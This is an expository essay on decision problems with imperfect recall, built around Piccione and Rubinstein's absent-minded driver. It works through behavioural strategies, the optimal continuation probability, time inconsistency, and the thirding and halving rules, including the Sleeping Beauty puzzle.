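# Choosing Strategies Rather Than Actions: Decisions an Agent Cannot Tell Apart

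## Actions, strategies and the absent-minded driver

In decision theory and game theory, an action is what an agent does on one occasion. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it can recognise. For most problems, looking for the best strategy gives the same result as looking for the best action at each step. The results can differ when an agent meets the same choice more than once and cannot tell one occasion from another. Such an agent cannot plan to go left the first time and right the second, because it will never know which time it is, so it needs one rule for all the occasions. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example, a driver who cannot tell two highway exits apart, and people have argued about it ever since.

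### Trees and information sets

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree with a single starting point, where each branch is an action. The agent chooses the branch at a decision point, and something outside the agent, such as a coin toss or the weather, determines it at a chance node, with fixed probabilities. Each path leads to an end point with a payoff, a number representing how much the agent values that outcome. To compare two plans, the agent calculates each plan's expected payoff by multiplying each payoff by its probability under that plan and adding the results.

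An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. When the agent is at one of them, it knows which set it is in but not which point. Suppose a coin has landed under an opaque cup and someone has to call heads or tails. The tree has two decision points, one for each way the coin fell, and both belong to one information set. If the cup were glass, the person could see the coin, and each point would be in its own information set. The formal definition, given in its current form in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also requires every point in a set to offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could work out where it was by looking at its options.

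### The driver

A man sits in a bar, planning his trip home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He knows he is absentminded and that, at an intersection, he won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second because he won't remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest making it the 17th intersection for readers who doubt that someone could lose count at two. They also rule out external memory aids, such as a tally on the dashboard, because allowing them would turn the problem into one about how much memory is worth acquiring.

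In the tree, the two intersections come one after the other on the same road and belong to a single information set, so whatever the driver decides in the bar applies at both. If he decides to exit, he ends up in the bad area, and if he decides to continue, he ends up at the motel. To get home, he would have to continue once and then exit. The tree contains that path, but no plan made of definite actions can produce it.

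Information sets sort the decision points into separate groups, so if the driver at the second intersection thinks he may be at the first, then at the first he must think he may be at the second. This limits the situations they can model. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a real person might recognise the first intersection on reaching it and still be unsure where he is at the second, and they think such a case needs a different framework.

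### Why might an agent confuse two situations?

Forgetting is the obvious reason an agent might confuse two decision points, and most of the subject's vocabulary comes from it, but the tree shows only which points the agent confuses, not why. A driver who remembered every intersection perfectly could be in the same position if he failed to work out that this one is the 17th. Piccione and Rubinstein note that this reading moves the topic towards bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited reasoning ability.

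The "agent" can also be an organisation, in a reading that Piccione and Rubinstein take from a 1957 paper by John Isbell. Its members share the same interests but act at different moments, and they follow common instructions, either because the instructions have to stay simple or because the members cannot easily communicate. For example, two clerks in an office might handle successive stages of a file, both following the same one-line manual and neither knowing which stage is on the desk. Neither clerk has forgotten anything, but the organisation as a whole still faces the driver's problem, and its manual is a strategy. Thompson (1952) had already suggested, in the RAND Corporation working paper *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, treating a "player" as a team whose members may be unable to communicate adequately during play.

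The team reading now has practical uses. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) apply it to software that runs on many machines without sharing all its information, and to a program that different users run in separate copies. They add that it is clear what a software agent will remember, whereas human memory is hard to predict.

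All these readings produce the same tree, but they suggest different interpretations of an information set. Head office writes the manual before any file arrives and the clerks carry it out, so it is natural to see an information set as a place where someone *executes* a strategy. The driver can think the whole problem through again when he reaches the intersection, so to him it looks like a place where he *makes* a decision. Piccione and Rubinstein's central complaint is that theorists had been able to switch between these two interpretations without noticing, because both gave the same answer in the problems they usually studied.

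### Perfect recall and absentmindedness

In all those usual problems, the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it once knew or did. Game theorists normally credit the idea to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, although Thompson's memorandum of January 1952 already attributes it to Kuhn and cites a note from 1950. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) quotes Kuhn's own explanation, which is that the rules of the game allow each player to remember everything she knew at her previous moves and all the choices she made there.

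An agent's experience at a decision point is the sequence of information sets it has met and actions it has taken, ending with its current information set. A problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set come with the same experience. The coin-guessing problem has perfect recall because the guesser's experience is the same whichever way the coin fell. The guesser doesn't know the result, but hasn't forgotten anything. The driver's problem lacks perfect recall because both intersections are in the same information set, D, but his experience is "D" at the first and "D, continue, D" at the second.

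Imperfect recall can be milder than the driver's. Suppose a woman parks her car to the left or the right of her front door in the evening, and by morning she has forgotten which. Her two possible mornings belong to one information set but follow different experiences, so perfect recall fails. But she knows that it is morning, and she will only live through one of the two. An agent is absentminded, like the driver, when two points of one information set lie on the same path, so that the agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), a paper on algorithms for such games, a player who always knows how many actions have been played so far cannot be absentminded, because the count separates any two points on a path. Such a count would tell the driver which intersection he had reached,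 but it wouldn't tell the woman where she had parked.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses Ritzberger's 1999 analysis, which splits perfect recall into three independent requirements: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. Absentmindedness violates the third requirement because the driver's information set comes after itself.

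### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set, including any that the agent will never reach if it follows the strategy. The driver has two pure strategies, "exit" and "continue". The woman with the car has four, since she picks a side to park on and a direction to walk in.

An agent can randomize in two ways. One is a mixed strategy, in which the agent makes a single random draw among its pure strategies before anything happens. The driver could toss a coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing. This never gets him home, because neither pure strategy does. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

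A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and the agent randomises independently on each visit. Let p be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection. He cannot tell the two intersections apart, so p is the same at both.

| Where the driver ends up | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first intersection | 0 | 1 − p |
| Continues, then exits at the second | 4 | p(1 − p) |
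| Continues twice, to the motel | 1 | p² |

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection to decide whether to exit, he gets home a quarter of the time. No pure or mixed strategy gets him home, and the best probability of exiting lies strictly between 0 and 1.

In the parked-car example, by contrast, the mixed strategy does better. Suppose the woman wants to keep thieves guessing about which side she uses. With a mixed strategy, she can draw "park left, walk left" half the time and "park right, walk right" the other half, and she always finds the car. If she uses a behavioural strategy and parks on each side equally often, she has to draw the walking direction anew in the morning, and she goes the wrong way half the time whatever chances she sets. The mixed strategy works only if the plan she drew in the evening still guides her in the morning, even though she has forgotten where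 she parked. Thompson saw the same kind of difficulty with teams. If the members cannot agree on a common strategy between plays, behavioural strategies are the natural thing to study.

Kuhn's theorem states when this choice makes no difference. As Foo and Schipper give it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability. They observe that nearly all of game theory and its applications assume perfect recall, and often rely on at least one direction of the theorem.

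### Planning ahead and deciding on the spot

Perfect recall also lets theorists ignore *when* the agent decides. Suppose a fishmonger expects a delivery with probability 0.6. If the fish arrive, she earns 50 by selling at a discount and 30 by selling at full price. When she plans at dawn, the discount adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 to her expected takings and full price adds 0.6 × 30 = 18. At noon, with the fish in front of her, she compares 50 with 30. She chooses the discount at either time, because multiplying both figures by 0.6 doesn't change which is larger.

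The argument carries over to cases where she is still unsure about something at noon. With perfect recall, her own past actions are the same at every point she might be at, so only chance can make one point more likely than another, and revising her plan does not change the odds. The general result, which Piccione and Rubinstein describe as well known, is that under perfect recall a strategy is optimal in advance exactly when the agent never reaches an information set where switching to another strategy would raise its expected payoff. Optimality is also easy to check, because a strategy is optimal if the agent cannot gain at any information set by changing only the action there, provided the agent's beliefs at information sets it never expects to reach are sensible.

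The driver has no such guarantee. The probability that he is at the second intersection depends on his own p, and a new resolution about "this" intersection may also apply at the other one. Theorists still disagree about what he should do once he is at an intersection.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Part of that disagreement is about how to evaluate a single act. Philosophers have two main theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. It weights each possible outcome by how likely the act's effects would make that outcome.

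Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that it does the act. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, so an act can score well because it is evidence of something good, even if the act does nothing to cause it.

EDT and CDT usually agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows how they can disagree, using a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. They know that they think alike. Each twin's cooperating is therefore good evidence that the other cooperates, but it has no influence on the other's choice. EDT recommends cooperating if the evidence is strong enough, and CDT recommends against it.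 The absent-minded driver is in some ways his own twin, because exiting now is evidence about what he does at the other intersection. If he is now at the second intersection, he has already made his choice at the first and can no longer influence it.

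## Why an agent that cannot tell its situations apart chooses a strategy

An agent can follow a rule only if it can tell when the rule applies. On the road, the driver can't tell which intersection he is at, so he can't follow "continue at the first intersection, exit at the second". Any rule he can follow gives the same instruction at both intersections.

Suppose the driver did somehow manage to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, on purpose and every time. Something must then have looked different to him at the second, in which case the two points never belonged in one information set and whoever drew the tree made a mistake. (Marks and partly reliable clues, which change what an agent can tell apart, raise questions of their own about which options it has.)

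An agent may also have to use a single instruction for situations that can never both happen. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, discuss a game from Piccione and Rubinstein in which chance moves left or right with equal probability and the agent sees the move. She can stop and get 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets what chance did and must pick left or right herself. If chance moved left, she gets 3 for picking left and loses 6 for picking right. If chance moved right, she gets 4 for picking right and loses 2 for picking left.

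She would average 3.5 if she always continued and then matched chance's move, but that requires different instructions at two points she cannot tell apart. The best plan she can carry out is to stop if chance moves left, continue if it moves right, and pick right at the last step, for an average of 3. Because she can give only one instruction for the last step, she stops after a left move so that she reaches that step only when picking right is correct. She has to compare whole strategies because an action that looks poor on its own can be part of the best one.

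### The best plan from the bar

If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, weighting his three payoffs by their probabilities gives an expected payoff of

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This rises from 0 when he always exits (p = 0), passes 1 at p = 1/3, and later falls back to 1 when he always continues (p = 1). The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The planning-optimal strategy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3. He could do this by rolling a die at each intersection and exiting on a 1 or a 2.

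Under the best plan, which uses the die, he ends up in the bad area on 1/3 of his trips, at home on 2/9 and at the motel on 4/9. A fair coin at each intersection would get him home slightly more often, on 1/4 of his trips, but it would also send him to the bad area half the time, so its expected payoff is only 1.25.

Randomising is worthwhile here because home is worth much more than the motel. If home is worth V and the other payoffs stay the same, the slope of the payoff at p = 1 is 2 − V. When V is 2 or less, he should always continue, because even a small chance of exiting loses him more in trips to the bad area than it gains him in trips home. When V is greater than 2, the best p is V/(2(V − 1)). This is 2/3 for V = 4 and approaches 1/2, the value that maximises his chance of getting home, as V grows.

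Even with the best plan, an agent that forgets can do much worse than one that remembers. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure this loss as the ratio of the best payoff with perfect recall to the best payoff without it. A driver who remembered the first intersection would get home every time and earn 4. His best payoff without that memory is 4/3, so the ratio is 3.

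### One toss at the start, or a fresh toss each time

Suppose the driver rolls the same die once, in the bar, and follows the result for the whole trip. With probability 2/3 he always continues and earns 1, and with probability 1/3 he always exits and earns 0. His expected payoff is 2/3, which is half of what he would get by rolling at each intersection and less than he would get by always continuing, because a single roll never gets him home.

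The separate rolls help because they are independent of each other, and rolling on the road makes no difference in itself. If he used the last digit of his own number plate to decide, he would do no better than by rolling in the bar, since the digit is the same at both intersections. The last digit on the plate of whichever car is in front of him would work much better.

He could also randomise in both ways, by drawing a value of p in the bar and then using it at each intersection. Halpern and Pass call this a behavioural strategy mixture. It doesn't help a lone driver, because his expected payoff is then an average of payoffs that are each at most 4/3. It can matter against an opponent. Halpern and Pass allow players to use these mixtures because a game of Isbell's, which they cite, has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone) in either mixed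 or behavioural strategies.

The two ways of randomising also differ in how much the agent must remember. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats behavioural strategies as the natural choice for games with imperfect recall, on the ground that a mixed strategy coordinates actions across information sets and so implicitly assumes memory. A driver who rolls a die in the bar has to remember the result when he reaches an intersection. If he rolls at each intersection instead, he doesn't even have to remember his plan, since he can work out the 2/3 again there.

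That only works when there is a single best strategy. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs of their left-or-right game so that on either side a correct match earns 3 and a wrong one loses 6. Two plans are now equally good, with an average of 2.5 each. The agent can stop on the left and always pick right, or stop on the right and always pick left. If she forgets which plan she adopted, she can work out at the last step that both were optimal, but not which one she is following. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop on either side and take the 2. So the agent sometimes has to choose a strategy in advance and remember it, because she can't recover it by recalculating.

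All of this assumes that the driver can randomise, for example by rolling a die. Piccione and Rubinstein object to taking this for granted in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to the first round of responses. They argue that rationality is always about choosing from a given set of alternatives, and that this set need not include random devices. Without such a device, the driver's best plan is to continue every time, which earns him 1.

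### When can randomising help?

If a decision problem has no absentmindedness, then for any way of randomising there is a pure strategy that does at least as well. If the problem does have absentmindedness, one can assign payoffs to the end points of its tree so that some randomised strategy beats every pure one. Isbell proved this in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof as their Proposition 1.

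The proof of the first half starts with any behavioural strategy and considers one information set, holding the agent's behaviour everywhere else fixed. Without absentmindedness, the agent passes through this set at most once on any path, so it draws an action there at most once. Its overall expected payoff is therefore an average of the payoffs it would get by choosing each action there for certain, weighted by the probabilities it gives those actions. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the agent can put all the probability on the best action and lose nothing. Repeating this step for the other information sets, one at a time, produces a pure strategy at least as good as the original.

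Suppose the woman who forgets where she parked now wants only to find her car. She parks on the left with probability 0.6 and walks left in the morning with probability 0.7, so she finds the car with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If she doesn't change how she parks, always walking left succeeds with probability 0.6 and always walking right with probability 0.4, so she should always walk left. Once she always walks left, she is certain to find the car if she always parks on the left. These two changes raise her probability of success from 0.54 to 1, and neither could have lowered it.

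The proof fails for the driver because it treats the payoff as an average. He may randomize at the same information set twice on one trip, so his p gets multiplied by itself and by 1 − p. At p = 2/3, the weighted average of his two pure payoffs would be 2/3, but his actual expected payoff is 4/3, higher than either of them. Tewolde and colleagues describe the general case, in which the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent may have to make on the way to an end point. Absentmindedness adds powers and products of probabilities from a single information set, and with these terms the payoff can peak at a probability between 0 and 1.

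The second half uses a path that visits one information set twice, with the agent acting differently on the two visits. The end of that path has a payoff of 1, and every other end point has a payoff of 0. No pure strategy reaches the end of the path, because it repeats its action on the second visit. Any behavioural strategy that gives every action some chance reaches it some of the time. In the driver's tree, this means the driver gets a payoff only for getting home.

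The second half means only that randomising is worthwhile for *some* payoffs. An equally absentminded driver whose home is worth 2 or less gains nothing by rolling a die. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) gives a case where randomising does harm. A driver with the same poor memory is running from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or further along the highway. A camera at the second exit guarantees that she is caught if she leaves there. She earns 1 if she escapes and 0 otherwise. If the policeman is equally likely to be in either place, always exiting and always continuing each succeed half the time, but tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds only 3/8 of the time. She can escape only by taking the same action at every exit she reaches, and separate tosses sometimes make her continue past the first exit and leave at the second.

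Researchers still rely on the first half. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies how much extra information is worth to an agent. It excludes absentmindedness throughout, so it can find the best achievable payoff by considering only pure strategies. The first half also applies to Isbell's organisations. The manual for a chain of clerks needs to include coin tosses only if the same file can pass through two clerks who are following the same instruction.

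Milder forgetting can still lower an agent's payoff. Berker and colleagues describe an agent who sees one of n options picked at random, has to copy the choice immediately, and then has to copy it again after forgetting it. With six options, she gets the second copy right one time in six, whether she randomises or always names the same option. Perfect recall would make her payoff six times higher. They also prove that, for a single agent, such losses arise only from chance or absentmindedness, so in a problem with neither, such as the parked car, the agent's best plan does as well as it would with perfect recall.

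### The 17th intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a 17th intersection for sceptical readers. More generally, suppose the driver earns 1 for exiting at the k-th intersection and nothing otherwise. He has to continue k − 1 times and then exit, so if he continues with probability p at each intersection, he succeeds with probability p^(k−1)(1 − p). This is highest when p = (k − 1)/k. If the road went on forever, this value of p would make him exit at the k-th intersection on average.

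| Exit he needs | Best p | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1/2 | 25% |
| 3rd | 2/3 | 14.8% |
| 10th | 9/10 | 3.9% |
| 17th | 16/17 | 2.2% |

For the 17th exit, his chance is (16/17)^16 × 1/17, or about 0.0223. For the kth exit, when k is large, it is roughly 0.37/k, so doubling the number of the exit about halves his chance. He also has to get the probabilities right, because with a fair coin at every intersection he would leave at the 17th about once in 131,000 trips.

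The formula is a special case of a rule that Berker and colleagues prove for problems without chance moves. At each information set, an agent that wants to reach a particular end point should give each action a probability equal to the share of visits to that set on which the path to the end point requires that action. The path to the 17th exit requires "continue" on 16 of 17 visits, so p is 16/17. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the agent's chance of reaching the end point.

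By this measure, a path is hardest to follow when it needs the two actions equally often. Berker and colleagues give the example of an agent who must play left for the first half of the rounds and right for the second half, but whose memory is wiped after each round. His best strategy is to flip a fair coin each round. Over 16 rounds, this succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. The driver looking for the 17th exit succeeds about once in 45 attempts, because he needs to do something different only once.

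### Same instruction, same action, and cause

The calculations so far depend on a fairly weak claim, that one instruction applies at every point of an information set. This claim is easy to confuse with two stronger ones, that the agent *does* the same thing each time and that its choice on one occasion *causes* its choice on the others.

The claim about instructions follows from the definition of a strategy, and dropping it changes the problem. The economist Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first intersection and each taking the other's behaviour as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the two agents could then settle into a pattern where one always exits and the other always continues. If the exiting agent comes first, the trip ends in the bad area, and if he comes second, it ends at home, so the average payoff is 2. That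 is better than 4/3, but the driver can't achieve it, because he has no way to tell at an intersection which of the two agents he is supposed to be.

The driver must take the same action at both intersections if he uses a pure strategy, but not if he rolls a die. Under the best plan, he gets home on 2/9 of his trips, by continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second, and he follows the same instruction at both. Similarly, if a manual tells two clerks to roll a die and reject the file on a 1 or a 2, both can be obeying it when the first passes the file on and the second rejects it.

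Nothing in the tree supports the claim about causes. The driver's action at the first intersection determines whether he reaches the second, but it doesn't affect how the die will land there. Even under "always continue", his two actions are sure to match because both follow from the same plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, whom Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, thought that the driver at one intersection decides only what happens there, although he knows that any reasoning that is right at one must be right at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein call these assumptions plausible but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem.

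In the bar, the driver chooses one number, p, that will apply at every intersection he meets. The best choice is 2/3, whether or not a later change of mind at one intersection would carry over to the other.

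## Beliefs about where one is, and the conflict with the plan

When the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders his plan, he has to ask which intersection he is at, a question he didn't have in the bar. His answer can make the plan look wrong.

The conflict is easiest to see if he can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue every time, which gets him to the motel for a payoff of 1. This plan takes him through both intersections on every trip, so Piccione and Rubinstein have him give each a probability of 1/2 when he arrives at one. Exiting would get him 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so he expects 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing. Exiting looks better whenever he gives the second intersection a probability above 1/4.

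Suppose this convinces him to exit, and he then realizes that he would have reasoned the same way at the first intersection. He would have exited there, so he can't be at the second now. He must be at the first, where exiting is worth 0, so he should continue. But if he should continue, he would have continued at the first intersection too, so he might now be at the second, and exiting looks good again. Whichever pure strategy he thinks he is following, he has a reason to do the opposite.

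Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it later wants to abandon it. This usually happens because the person's tastes change, as when a dieter who planned to skip dessert sees the trolley, or because the person learns how some chance event turned out. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that neither has happened to the driver, who has only reached an intersection, as he was certain he would.

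In the left-or-right game, the agent plans to stop and take 2 if chance moves left, but once she sees that it has, she would rather continue and pick left for 3. She too wants to change her plan, but she has learned something since making it, and her difficulty is getting the new instruction to her later, forgetful self.

### Two rules for beliefs about location

A driver who rolls a die at each intersection to decide whether to exit is less likely to be at the second intersection than at the first, because he sometimes exits at the first. The size of the difference depends on how he counts.

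Thirding uses the frequency of visits. If he made the trip 900 times with p = 2/3, he would arrive at the first intersection 900 times and at the second 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 arrivals, or 3/5, would be at the first. In general, the rule is

probability of being at a point = chance of reaching that point ÷ expected number of visits to its information set.

The driver reaches the first intersection with certainty and the second with probability p, so when he is at an intersection, he gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) to its being the first. Tewolde and colleagues use the same formula for any information set and call it generalized thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that its resemblance to Bayes' formula, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, is only in the notation. Bayes' formula divides by a probability, but 1 + p is usually more than 1 and so is not a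 probability.

Halving divides the probability of each whole trip equally among the intersections it reaches. A trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p and reaches only the first intersection, which gets all of that probability. A trip that continues past the first exit has probability p and reaches both intersections, so each gets p/2. The first intersection's total is 1 − p + p/2, or 1 − p/2.

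| Chance of continuing (p) | Belief in being at the first intersection, thirding | Belief in being at the first intersection, halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two rules agree when p is 0 or 1, so the driver who always continues faces the same conflict whichever rule he uses. They also agree in any problem without absentmindedness, because no path then passes through the same information set more than once. Piccione and Rubinstein use thirding in their analysis but also find halving reasonable, and say they have no firm view about which is right.

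### Sleeping Beauty

The names of the two rules come from a puzzle that philosophers took up from this literature. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes researchers who put someone to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking give her a drug that makes her forget it. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

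Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein's paper includes the puzzle as an unnamed example and gives both answers. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

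Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on long-run frequencies. Suppose the first waking is on Monday and the second, if there is one, is on Tuesday. If the sleeper learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so she should find "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" equally likely. The researchers could also wait to toss the coin until after Monday's waking, since they only need it to decide about Tuesday. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would know that the fair coin had not been tossed yet, and should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Monday". All three possibilities are equally likely and only one of them involves heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

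The version with the late toss has the same structure as the driver's road. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) imagines a driver with a fair coin who exits on heads and continues on tails. When she is at an intersection, there are three possibilities: she is at the first and the coin will land heads, she is at the first and the coin will land tails, or she is at the second. A thirder gives each possibility 1/3. A halfer gives the first possibility 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

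Halving has an awkward consequence here. If a halfer with a fair coin learns that she is at the first intersection and updates in the ordinary way, she must think the coin she is about to toss has only a 1/3 chance of landing tails. Schwarz calculates that, in general, when the chance of continuing is p, her degree of belief that she will continue is p/(2 − p). For the driver's die, four of whose six faces mean "continue", this is 1/2. Schwarz defends halving and accepts this consequence. The advantage of halving is that arriving at an intersection doesn't change halfers' beliefs about how the trip will end.

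### Reconsidering the randomised plan

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict remains when the driver can randomise. Let α be his belief that this is the first intersection. Suppose that he picks a new p now and will also use it at the second intersection if he has yet to reach it. At the first intersection, his prospects are the same as in the bar, 4p − 3p². At the second, he has a chance p of the motel and 1 − p of home, worth 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

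α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

If he holds α fixed, the slope of this expression in p is 7α − 3 − 6αp. The best p is therefore (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if α is below 3/7. This equals the planned 2/3 only if α = 1, so he is satisfied with his plan only if he is sure he hasn't passed an intersection yet. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable in someone who continues two times out of three.

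A thirder who has been following the plan has α = 3/5, so his best p is 1/3. He now expects 9/5 from switching to 1/3 and 8/5 from keeping to 2/3. Judged from the bar, though, a plan with p = 1/3 is worth only 1, the same as continuing every time.

He could not stop at 1/3 either. If he had been continuing with probability 1/3, he would give the first intersection a probability of 3/4, and the best p would be 1/2. Substituting 1/(1 + p) for α in the formula shows that a driver who believes he has been using p wants to switch to 2/3 − p/2. Starting from 2/3, he moves to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, then 11/24, with each change half as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

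He would settle at p = 4/9, where the old and new values are the same. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the agent never reaches an information set where a different strategy for the rest of the problem would raise its expected payoff. For a thirding driver, 4/9 is the only time-consistent strategy. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he gets from 2/3. The best plan is therefore not time consistent. With halving beliefs, the same calculation also rules out 2/3, because the only time-consistent strategy is then p = 1/2.

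One can question holding α fixed, because α depends on the p that the driver uses. Schwarz considers it a mistake, as do several commenters on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If α changes with p, a thirder's best p is about 0.53, which isn't 2/3 either. Whether α should change depends on what the driver thinks he controls by choosing now.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the agent's beliefs can conflict with the plan even when he may randomise but does best not to. In a road version of their example, a driver goes through two intersections that he can't tell apart and then a toll gate that he can recognise, turning left or right at each. He gets 1 for going left all three times, 3 for left, right, right, and 0 for anything else. The best plan is always to go left, and no randomising does better. Yet if he is at an intersection and thinks it equally likely to be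 the first or the second, he expects 1.5 from going right from then on, compared with 1 from keeping to the plan.

### The jump from 4/3 to 8/5

The driver comes to value his plan differently on the road, even if he never considers changing it. In the bar, he values the trip at 4/3. When he reaches an intersection, thirding beliefs lead him to value it at 8/5, although p is the same. Grove and Halpern (1997) pointed this out in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, and Piccione and Rubinstein quote their description. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At an intersection he would refuse it, although he knew in the bar that he would reach one.

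The increase comes from counting visits to intersections instead of trips. Of 900 trips with p = 2/3, 300 end in the bad area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. A trip to the bad area includes one visit, and any other trip includes two. Of the 1,500 visits, 300 are therefore on trips to the bad area, 400 on trips home and 800 on trips to the motel. When the driver works out how his trip is likely to end, given that he is at an intersection, he counts each trip with a positive payoff twice.

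| | In the bar | At an intersection, thirding | At an intersection, halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad area (0) | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Home (4) | 2/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel (1) | 4/9 | 8/15 | 4/9 |
| Expected payoff | 4/3 | 8/5 | 4/3 |

Halving removes the jump because each trip keeps its original probability however many visits it includes. Grove and Halpern compare the two ways of assigning probabilities and find that only halving always preserves the original valuation. They also claim that the expected value of a game partway through isn't well defined under absentmindedness, so for them the figure of 8/5 has no settled meaning.

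The jump doesn't depend on the driver having a choice. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that exits or continues with equal probability at each of two intersections. He can't tell the intersections apart and has no control over the car. At the start, he gives a probability of 1/4 to reaching the end of the road. At an intersection he gives it 1/3, since he has a 2/3 chance of being at the first, where the car must continue twice to reach the end, and a 1/3 chance of being at the second, where it must continue once. If someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end, he should refuse it at the start, where he would lose $5 on average, and buy it at an intersection, where he expects to gain $3.33.

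Aumann and colleagues see no inconsistency here because the two purchases are different. A passenger at the start is like one who knows he is at the first intersection. A passenger who decides to buy at an intersection buys at every intersection the car reaches. He then holds one worthless ticket if the car leaves at the first exit, two worthless tickets if it leaves at the second, and two winning tickets if it reaches the end. His average gain over a whole trip is $5.

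Counting visits is a sensible way to value tickets, which pay out for every visit, but the driver's trip pays out only once. Suppose he is offered 3/2 at each intersection to give up the trip. Valuing the trip at 8/5, he would refuse every time and earn 4/3 on average, though accepting at the first intersection would have given him 3/2 for certain. A thirder's beliefs may be good estimates of where he is and still mislead him if he uses them to price the whole trip.

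### Keeping a plan and maximising now

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two principles that they find hard to give up. Under the first, a person who has chosen an optimal strategy doesn't need to check it again while carrying it out unless their information or preferences have changed. The driver's haven't changed, so he should keep p at 2/3. Under the second, a person should always maximise their expected payoff given their current beliefs. The driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, so if he can freely choose p for the rest of the trip, he should switch to 1/3.

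In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein turn this into a test. Suppose a program in the car computes the rational strategy from the payoffs, and the driver runs it at each intersection. He can then follow its result, or delete the program and install another that will continue with some fixed probability at every intersection from now on. If the original program does compute the rational strategy, it seems that he should never want to delete it. But suppose it returns a 2/3 probability of continuing, and he believes that he accepted that result at any earlier intersection. He then raises his expected payoff by replacing it with a program whose probability of continuing is between 0 and 2/3. He would have no reason to delete the program only if it returned 4/9, and Piccione and Rubinstein add that it would be easy to devise another test that 4/9 fails.

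Elga's account of Sleeping Beauty weakens the principle about keeping plans, at least as a principle about beliefs. He counts something as new information only if it rules out a way the world might be. By that standard Beauty gets none on Monday, and the drug hasn't affected her yet. He still thinks she should lower her confidence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because what day it is has become relevant to how the coin landed, as it wasn't before the experiment. If he is right, a rational person can foresee a change in their own beliefs and have no reason to make it early. But this doesn't show that the driver should change his *plan*. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly argues that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road, but that this only appears to give him a reason to abandon it.

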